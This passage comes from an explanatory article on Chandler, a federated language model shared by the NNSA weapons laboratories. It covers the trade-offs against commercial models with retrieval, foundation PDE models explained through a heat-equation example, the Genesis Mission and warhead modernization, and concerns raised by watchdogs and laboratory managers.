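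### Whether an adapted model is worth training

Chandler's developers started with Llama models from 2024, but frontier models, the most capable ones available, improve every few months. A newer commercial model given a Sandia report through retrieval could reason about it better than a smaller, older model trained on that report.

NNSA's showpiece is Aires Tide, a test vehicle for measuring the conditions a weapon meets on the way to its target. Here too, the laboratories designed the vehicle with a commercial frontier model on classified computers, according to NNSA head Brandon Williams in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026). Neither Williams nor the agency's announcement mentions Chandler.

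The adapted weights are also short-lived, because the team has to repeat the training each time it changes the base model. Federated averaging can't merge a trained Llama with Nemotron because their internal structures differ.

This is less of a problem for Hammond, who wants to retrain models regularly anyway. The team can reuse the procedure and the prepared text with any open model, and retraining need not be a major computing project. Training the 8-billion-weight model on Sandia's third of the public papers took 15 hours on four H100s. Sandia's initial collection of laboratory documents is about a fifth as long, so two passes through it should take roughly three hours. For the largest model, the same calculation gives two and a half hours on 64 MI300As. Waiting between rounds would add to these times, and reinforcement learning would take far more computing. Testing and approving a new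 version could easily take longer than training it.

Another argument for open models is that they make the laboratories less dependent on suppliers. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company disabled them for all customers to comply. A model copied onto an isolated government computer would keep running after such an order, so the risk is mainly to online services and future updates. Open weights that the laboratories already hold carry even less risk, though the project still depends on companies to publish good open models.

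The commercial licence for OpenAI's model might allow further training, but its terms are not public. The weights are already on a Los Alamos computer, so the obstacle may be more contractual than technical. If OpenAI agreed, the laboratories could use federated learning to train small adapters for the model and exchange only the adapters.

For questions that one laboratory's documents can answer, a commercial model with retrieval is probably the better choice at present. It reasons better, shows its sources and can be given new reports quickly. The case for federated training is stronger when useful knowledge is spread thinly across all three archives, but nobody has published a measurement of that benefit. Engineers could measure it by writing a few hundred questions and comparing the model on Venado with Chandler, each with and without retrieval.

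The NNSA has remained open to other approaches. Soon after the Genesis Mission began, it asked companies and universities for ideas on developing classified AI, preparing training data and forming partnerships, with replies due in January 2026.

### From language to physical equations

Rajamanickam presented the project at the AI+ Expo, a Washington technology fair with 20,000 visitors, in a talk on federated language models for NNSA's national security data. Sandia Lab News called the capabilities shown there "mission-ready", which is hard to reconcile with the barriers Carlson mentioned three months later. Its article contains no new results for Chandler.

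The team is reusing its software for a different kind of model, which may be the more important development of 2026. Carlson writes that the workflow will train large "Foundation PDE models" as part of the Genesis Mission.

A PDE, or partial differential equation, relates how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. For the temperature T along a metal rod, the equation is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

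where α measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. To solve it on a computer, a program divides the rod into points and repeatedly updates each point i from its neighbours:

new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + r(Tᵢ₋₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₊₁)

The number r depends on α, the time step and the distance between points. If r is 0.25 and three neighbouring points are at 20, 80 and 20 degrees, the middle one falls to 80 + 0.25 × (20 − 160 + 20) = 50 degrees. Weapons simulations solve much harder equations for fluids, shock waves and radiation, at an enormous number of points.

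A foundation PDE model is a neural network trained on the results of many such simulations. Given the current temperatures, pressures or velocities, it predicts the state many steps later in one calculation. Training reduces the difference between its predictions and the simulated results. The federated software need not change, because it averages weights in the same way whether the model was trained on text or on simulation results.

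The method may suit simulations better than reports. A laboratory's simulation files can be so large that moving them is difficult even with permission. Researchers can also check a prediction by running the ordinary simulation. And no company can sell a model already trained on the laboratories' private simulations, so there is less commercial competition. But small errors build up when the model bases new predictions on its earlier ones, and weights trained on weapons simulations could reveal design information. Carlson gives no details of the equations, the data or the laboratories involved.

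The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is much larger than this project. The Department of Energy has set 26 challenges for it, and Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven on nuclear weapons and national security. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects. Carlson doesn't say whether the PDE work is one of them.

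### Shortening a decade of work

Sandia National Laboratories hopes to use the project's models to shorten weapons modernization work, which is extensive. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* covers seven simultaneous warhead modernization programmes, and Congress has separately provided $115 million to speed up nuclear security work with AI.

A language model could help with two of the Genesis challenges. One is to search the department's old test results and research notes, some of them handwritten or on film, so that designers might find an earlier answer instead of repeating a test. Another is to improve the handoff between weapon designers and the plants that make the parts. A plant might learn, for example, why a drawing specifies an awkward material.

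Many delays have nothing to do with finding information, so a model trained on every old weapons report would not prevent them. The new Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 will cost $10.35 billion, and NNSA has moved its completion to January 2032. The budget document lists contractor performance, supply chains, labour shortages and overly optimistic planning among the causes.

NNSA (2026) says AI, supercomputing and 3D printing made Aires Tide 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing, but doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the printing. The vehicle completed two test drops in May, but a test vehicle is much simpler to approve than a nuclear warhead.

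Faster work could lead to new weapons as well as refurbished ones. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that NNSA requested $499 million for a programme to design and prototype advanced systems quickly, up from $305 million for its predecessor programmes. Williams wants weapons beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions.

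### Concerns and replies

Chandler answers questions about documents, so it hardly raises the concern many people first have about AI in nuclear work, that a machine could launch weapons. Williams says that designing warheads is separate from deciding to use them, a decision only the President may make. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that nobody is proposing to let AI decide on a launch.

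The worry about an arms race is more relevant, because the project's purpose is speed. Williams argues that the United States is in a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race, and that the ability to field tailored weapons quickly discourages rivals from introducing new ones. Rivals might instead speed up their own programmes, and Williams offers no evidence on which response is more likely.

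Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near Livermore, fears that AI will speed up weapons work while public oversight stays as slow and limited as it is now. More of the reasoning behind a decision could end up in classified data and model outputs that outsiders can't examine. The group wants independent checks, clear rules on when staff may use AI, and accountability for bad advice. Williams promises that human experts will remain responsible, but that would not let the public examine more of the reasoning.

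It also warns that a model relying on outdated records could leave workers without proper protection. Training on an archive creates this risk because a 1985 report and its 2005 correction both influence the weights, and the model may give the old limit without a date or source. The department seems aware of the problem. Its plan for AI in nuclear safety paperwork calls for auditable systems and documents of known origin, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Chandler would need to be paired with retrieval to meet that standard.

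Managers inside the laboratories are more concerned about moving too slowly. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* quotes Chrisma Jackson, a Sandia director, as saying that "not taking a risk is a risk". Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of Los Alamos' AI office for national security, raised a longer-term problem with Vox: if AI does the routine work that junior scientists used to learn from, the laboratories will have to train them another way. They will still need people who can tell when the model has misinterpreted an old report.
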